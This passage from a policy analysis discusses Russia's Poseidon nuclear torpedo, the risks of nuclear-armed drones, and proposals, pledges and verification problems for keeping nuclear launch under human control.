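On any of these assumptions, a Poseidon launched from northern waters would take between one and a half and three days to reach its target, which could make a war harder to end. Suppose that Russia launched one from near Bear Island and agreed to a ceasefire the next morning. Unless Russia could recall the weapon, it would destroy an American city more than a day after the ceasefire. Russia could warn Washington and reveal the torpedo's route, but the United States might suspect a trick or fail to intercept it.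 Missiles can't be recalled either, but they land before anyone has time to negotiate.

How serious the problem is depends on when Russia would fire. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first nuclear exchange, when a ceasefire might save little. However, a Russian commander who expected to lose the submarine might want to launch early, while diplomats were still talking. Poseidon's long journey adds to that pressure, because a torpedo meant to arrive soon after the missiles would have to leave a day or two before them.

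Launching closer to the target would shorten the dangerous period, but a torpedo already waiting off the American coast could strike with little warning, and unlike a missile it would produce no plume for satellites to detect. This helps reconcile Lowther and McGiffin's fear that underwater nuclear drones leave too little time to respond with Horowitz and colleagues' worry about the days that one might spend on its way.

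### Keeping Poseidon hidden and under control

Recalling Poseidon would solve the ceasefire problem only if the order reached it. In his chapter on Russian nuclear forces in Boulanin's volume, Petr Topychkanov points out that staying in contact might reveal Poseidon's position. Radio works poorly underwater, so a submerged craft usually has to come near the surface or put up an antenna. Extremely low-frequency signals reach much deeper, and Russia has a transmitter for them, but they carry very little information and the receiver needs a long trailing wire. Poseidon might receive a simple order to turn back without transmitting anything. Russia would not know whether it had obeyed unless it replied, and an enemy might detect the reply. Hackers might also be able to exploit a channel for orders.

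Poseidon may not be easy to hide. Putin called it quiet, but Horowitz and colleagues note that the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this. Fast underwater craft generally make more noise than slow ones, so Poseidon may have to travel slowly to stay quiet. At 10 knots, the journey from the Denmark Strait would take more than ten days. At 70 knots, it might still get through despite the noise, because few torpedoes could catch it, but the United States would have many hours to hear it coming and decide how to respond.

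Sutton also doubts that Poseidon depends on advanced artificial intelligence. He expects simple operating modes and a fairly direct route, because simple systems are more reliable. One Russian report, however, suggested that Poseidon could use advanced artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces, and Geist and Lohn write that recent progress in the field made the necessary autonomy possible. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

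If Sutton is right, Poseidon needs little more independence than a ballistic missile, so it is weak evidence for the theory that insecure states accept risky automation. Its small reactor is more novel than its autonomy, and has to run for days with nobody aboard to deal with a fault.

Poseidon's reactor could cause harm even if Russia never used the weapon in a war. A chapter in SIPRI's second volume examines the radioactive contamination that would result if a propulsion reactor exploded, a separate danger from the warhead. An explosion in August 2019 at a naval test site on the White Sea gave some idea of the risk. It killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. US officials concluded that the specialists had been recovering a nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile from the seabed.

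The amount of contamination would depend partly on how long the reactor had been running, because long-lived radioactive waste builds up in the fuel. A brief test would produce relatively little, but a Poseidon that patrolled under its own power for months would contain much more. If it broke down in deep water, Russia might be unable to find it.

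## Proposals to ban or restrict nuclear-armed drones

No treaty forbids a state from putting a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or submarine. Governments have so far promised only that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which still allows a nuclear-armed drone as long as a person gives the order to fire. A ban on uncrewed launch platforms would forbid that drone, but it would not stop anyone from automating the launch of missiles in silos.

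### What scholars have asked for

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), Alexander Velez-Green argued that nuclear bombers should keep their crews. He accepted that militaries should automate many other tasks, but he doubted that Moscow agreed with him about bombers. In 2012 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, Anatoly Zhikharev, had said that Russia was considering a pilotless nuclear bomber. In July 2016 unnamed officials told the Russian outlet *Pravda* that a planned hypersonic bomber would have an uncrewed version. Ten years later, Horowitz still describes Russian uncrewed bombers as a subject of speculation by Russian sources.

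Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out two separate rules in a report on artificial intelligence and international stability from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (CNAS 2021). The first would require nuclear powers to keep humans in control of every launch decision, which would exclude systems like Dead Hand. The second would require them to give up uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines, fighters and bombers, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. It would exempt one-way delivery vehicles.

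Horowitz and Scharre offered both rules as ideas to study, without endorsing either. They thought the platform ban might be easier to negotiate than most limits, because they knew of no state that had deployed such platforms and because governments could reverse the ban if the technology became safe and necessary. They also thought the first rule might give a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack more reason to strike first, because it could not automate its retaliation.

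By 2024 Scharre supported a US ban. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) urged the US Defense Department to declare that it would not put nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms. Like Horowitz and colleagues, they objected that a nuclear-armed drone on patrol would rely on radio links and software before anyone had decided to attack. The failures they cited include a small US Army drone that lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona in 2017 and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

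Some scholars wanted the United States to commit to limits on nuclear-armed drones first and persuade other states later, as it had done with anti-satellite weapons. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because after the United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, more than thirty states made the same promise, but Russia and China did not. Allies with no plans to build nuclear-armed drones would probably join a US pledge. The pledge would still constrain the US Air Force, which is acquiring a bomber that can fly without a crew, and the Navy, which is acquiring large uncrewed submarines.

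Zachary Kallenborn, a US analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, is more concerned with machines that decide for themselves. Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, discusses the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983. Petrov doubted the alarm because the computer showed only a handful of missiles, the system was new and radar had not confirmed the launch. A machine programmed to act on the computer's high-confidence warning would have started a war. Kallenborn also fears that an enemy could deceive the software. Researchers have shown that changing a single pixel can make image-recognition software mislabel an aircraft.

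Kallenborn has proposed a limited ban. In a 2020 article for *Foreign Policy*, he argued that governments should stop trying to outlaw all autonomous weapons and concentrate on the most dangerous, including drone swarms and autonomous nuclear weapons. He opposes rapidly abolishing nuclear weapons. His proposal would cover a nuclear bomber whose software determined when to attack, but not one flown by a remote pilot.

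Michael Klare's programme is the broadest and does not single out nuclear-armed drones. In *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, Klare (2023) proposes starting with public education and unofficial meetings of experts. Governments would then take steps on their own, hold talks on strategic stability and agree on non-binding rules before negotiating treaties. His priorities for binding agreements are to prohibit attacks on nuclear command systems, prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines and mobile missiles, and keep humans in control of automated decision aids. Protecting submarines and mobile missiles could indirectly reduce demand for nuclear-armed drones, if states build such drones mainly because they fear for their existing forces.

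In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Arms Control Association director Kimball (2026) makes the most demanding proposal for checking a human-control pledge. He calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to account. He wants a formal commitment, ideally binding, with regular reports by military officials and independent audits.

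| Proposal | What it would forbid | Whom it would bind | How others would check | Would it allow a remotely piloted nuclear drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, first rule | Automatic nuclear launch | Nuclear-armed states | Left open | Yes |
| CNAS, second rule | Nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms | Nuclear-armed states | Left open | No |
| Depp and Scharre | The same platforms | The United States first | A public declaration, without inspections | No |
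| Klare, treaty stage | Attacks on nuclear command systems and swarm attacks on retaliatory forces | Mainly the United States, Russia and China | Partly by detecting violations | Yes |
| Kimball | Nuclear use without effective human control | The major nuclear-armed states | Official reports and independent audits | Yes |

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US nuclear policy review of that year repeated the commitment to keep a "human in the loop". Britain also promised in its defence strategy for artificial intelligence to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision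 to use nuclear weapons".

The Biden-Xi wording is the narrowest, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed American Reaper would comply if its remote pilot waited for the president's order. The three-power wording also covers carrying out that decision. A remotely piloted drone would still comply, but an autonomous drone that lost contact and had to choose whether to continue its attack might not, although cruise missiles already fly to their targets without human help.

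Britain's phrase "at all times" is the hardest to reconcile with an autonomous drone. British missile submarines stay silent for months, but each has a captain aboard with sealed instructions from the prime minister, whereas a drone out of contact would have only its software. The British statement does not mention drones, however, and a government that wanted one could argue that the drone's programming expressed political control.

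In a later interview, Depp and Scharre call China's 2024 agreement a valuable first step and describe the overall progress as modest (Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that Horowitz directs, says in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments have found it easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Russia, which is building Poseidon, joined neither the 2022 statement nor the 2024 one.

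Efforts to get more countries to commit to human control over nuclear weapons have met resistance. The first draft of the US Political Declaration on military artificial intelligence, in February 2023, included this commitment, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. The final version, which about sixty countries have endorsed, left it out. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution deals with command systems, so even full compliance would not keep nuclear weapons off drones.

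US law follows the same pattern. In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to bar funding for any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass. Congress later included a milder statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that artificial intelligence should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A remotely piloted bomber would meet both standards. Depp and Scharre point to a stronger model from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" before strategic missile defences could fire. Such a law binds later administrations until Congress changes it, whereas a new president can drop a policy statement at once.

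### Whether the B-21 will always have a crew

The US B-21 bomber is the Western aircraft most likely to become a nuclear-armed drone, because it will carry nuclear weapons and may one day fly without a crew. Scholars most often quote General Robin Rand's 2016 remark that he liked having "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre take it to mean that the aircraft would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but they add that this was not official policy. Rand began his remark with "If you had to pin me down" and was expressing a preference.

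Horowitz goes further and writes that the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear role for the B-21, citing Rand's remark and the Air Force's earlier doubts about uncrewed nuclear strikes. When the Air Force unveiled the bomber in December 2022, it said that the design allowed for uncrewed flight but that it had made no decision to fly without a crew. An uncrewed, nuclear-armed B-21 therefore looks unlikely, but mostly because senior officers prefer a crew, and their successors could think differently.

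An American president might face little domestic opposition to a formal rule, because support for human control extends to conservatives who favour a strong nuclear force. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) wants the military to use artificial intelligence to study how wars escalate, but he concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and their execution probably outweigh the benefits.

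### Where to draw the line

A ban that exempts one-way weapons may exempt Poseidon, the weapon that supporters of a ban cite most often. Depp and Scharre describe Poseidon as an uncrewed platform that Russia could in principle send on patrol, but the rule in the 2021 CNAS report would allow Poseidon if it cannot return. The rule would allow a loitering cruise missile for the same reason.

The United States and Russia have already argued over whether armed drones count as cruise missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. Russia complained that this definition also covered American armed drones. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return from their missions. The two governments had not settled the dispute when the treaty ended in 2019.

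One remedy is to regulate when a weapon leaves human control instead of whether it can return. Depp and Scharre call for direct, physical control of nuclear weapons until someone decides to attack. A treaty based on this principle could forbid states to send out a nuclear weapon with nobody aboard before that decision. Russia could then keep Poseidon on a crewed submarine and fire it in retaliation, but could not leave it waiting off the American coast. The rule would also cover the loitering missile.

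Drafters would need to word a rule requiring physical control of nuclear weapons carefully. Launch crews for American land-based missiles work in bunkers miles from the silos, so a literal requirement would outlaw much of the existing US force. Limiting the rule to weapons that have left their bases would avoid this.

Optionally crewed bombers raise a different problem, because the same aircraft could comply with a ban on one flight and violate it on the next. A ban could forbid only uncrewed flights with nuclear weapons aboard. That would suit the US Air Force, but rivals could not check compliance by radar. A stricter ban would make each air force choose, for every aircraft, between a nuclear role and the ability to fly without a crew. It would be easier to check but would give the owner less flexibility.

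### Checking software and empty cockpits

The 2021 CNAS report acknowledges that inspectors cannot tell from outside how an aircraft's software will behave. Even access to the code would give little assurance, because the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. This is a serious objection to any treaty that limits autonomy, but it matters less for a ban on uncrewed platforms, which depends on whether people are aboard and whether the weapon is nuclear.

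Arms inspectors have some experience with the second question. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, the United States removed the nuclear equipment from some of its B-52 bombers and showed them to Russian inspectors. A similar procedure could let an air force fly converted bombers without crews. But Russia complained that it could not confirm the B-52 conversions were irreversible, and it would probably raise the same objection to B-21 conversions.

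Radiation detectors are another way to check for a nuclear warhead at close range. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists detected one on a cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. They had the Soviet government's permission, which no navy would give for a drone on a secret patrol. Radiation from a reactor like Poseidon's might also make the warhead harder to identify.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous craft in general behave, since other states can watch where a drone goes even if they cannot read its code. Governments could keep such craft out of disputed areas or mark them to show how autonomous they are. They could also sign an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Horowitz recommends such an agreement again in 2026. It might help prevent a collision or a mistaken attack,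 but it would not reveal which drones carried nuclear weapons, and a government could easily mark one falsely.

Governments may not need to verify every limit on nuclear-armed drones. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a state that wants strict control over its own weapons can adopt limits whatever its rivals do. This argument is persuasive for the United States, which gives up little by keeping crews on its bombers, but much weaker for a state that thinks it needs uncrewed weapons to survive a first strike.

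### Why Russia would give up Poseidon

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre argued that a ban would be easier to agree on because no country had yet deployed nuclear-armed drones. Russia has since built a submarine for its Poseidon torpedo and is preparing to put the torpedo on combat duty, so that argument will soon no longer apply to Russia.

Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to US missile defences, so the obvious trade, in theory, would be limits on Poseidon in exchange for limits on those defences. But Perry World House notes that President Donald Trump announced a large expansion of them, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025. The United States would have to restrain a project it regards as central to its defence in return for limits on a weapon that adds little to the threat Russia's missiles already pose.

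Russia would give up less by promising not to send Poseidon on patrol than by scrapping it. Moscow would keep its means of retaliation and avoid the risk of losing a reactor and a warhead at sea in peacetime. The United States would struggle to detect a violation, but it would be no worse off than it is now. Russia might still refuse, because its officials use the weapon to frighten other countries, and a torpedo that might already be offshore is more frightening than one known to be in port.

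### Negotiating after New START

In 2020, participants in SIPRI's workshops thought a treaty on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons was premature. New START, which was still in force then, expired on 5 February 2026, and Perry World House reports that no successor agreement limits US and Russian strategic forces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without a consensus document.

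New START never banned nuclear-armed drones, so its expiry did not legalise them. The treaty defined heavy bombers by range and armament, so a long-range nuclear drone would probably have counted towards its limits. It did not list nuclear torpedoes, but it gave each side the right to raise new kinds of strategic weapons in a joint commission. The expiry ended both the limits and that right. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed.

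China complicates any replacement for New START, which, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes, bound only the United States and Russia. The US official Christopher Yeaw said in April that Washington had sent both Russia and China proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball sees little result from them and writes that the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with either country on nuclear weapons.

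Most of the activity is on the lower steps of Klare's ladder. On 2 April 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, held a private meeting in Beijing on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI says 25 experts and officials attended. In May Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argued in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that specialists from the US and Chinese governments should work out what the 2024 pledge requires in practice. They concede that China has a poor record of keeping such agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but think talks would at least let each side explain how it would respond to particular acts. Such talks would be a good place to ask whether "human control" permits a nuclear-armed drone.

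Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly when they met in Washington in September. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents involving it. Lonergan notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification, and she regards them as confidence-building measures. The channel might carry a warning about a stray autonomous drone, but a remotely piloted drone that lost its radio link while carrying a nuclear weapon might not count as an AI incident.

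Perry World House is more hopeful about this route than about traditional arms control. It argues that militaries adopt artificial intelligence slowly enough for agreements to remain useful for years, and that concern about the technology could help nuclear talks advance. The approach fits the human-control pledge well. But a ban on uncrewed platforms would also have to cover remotely piloted aircraft that use hardly any artificial intelligence, and negotiators assigned to artificial intelligence could easily leave them out.
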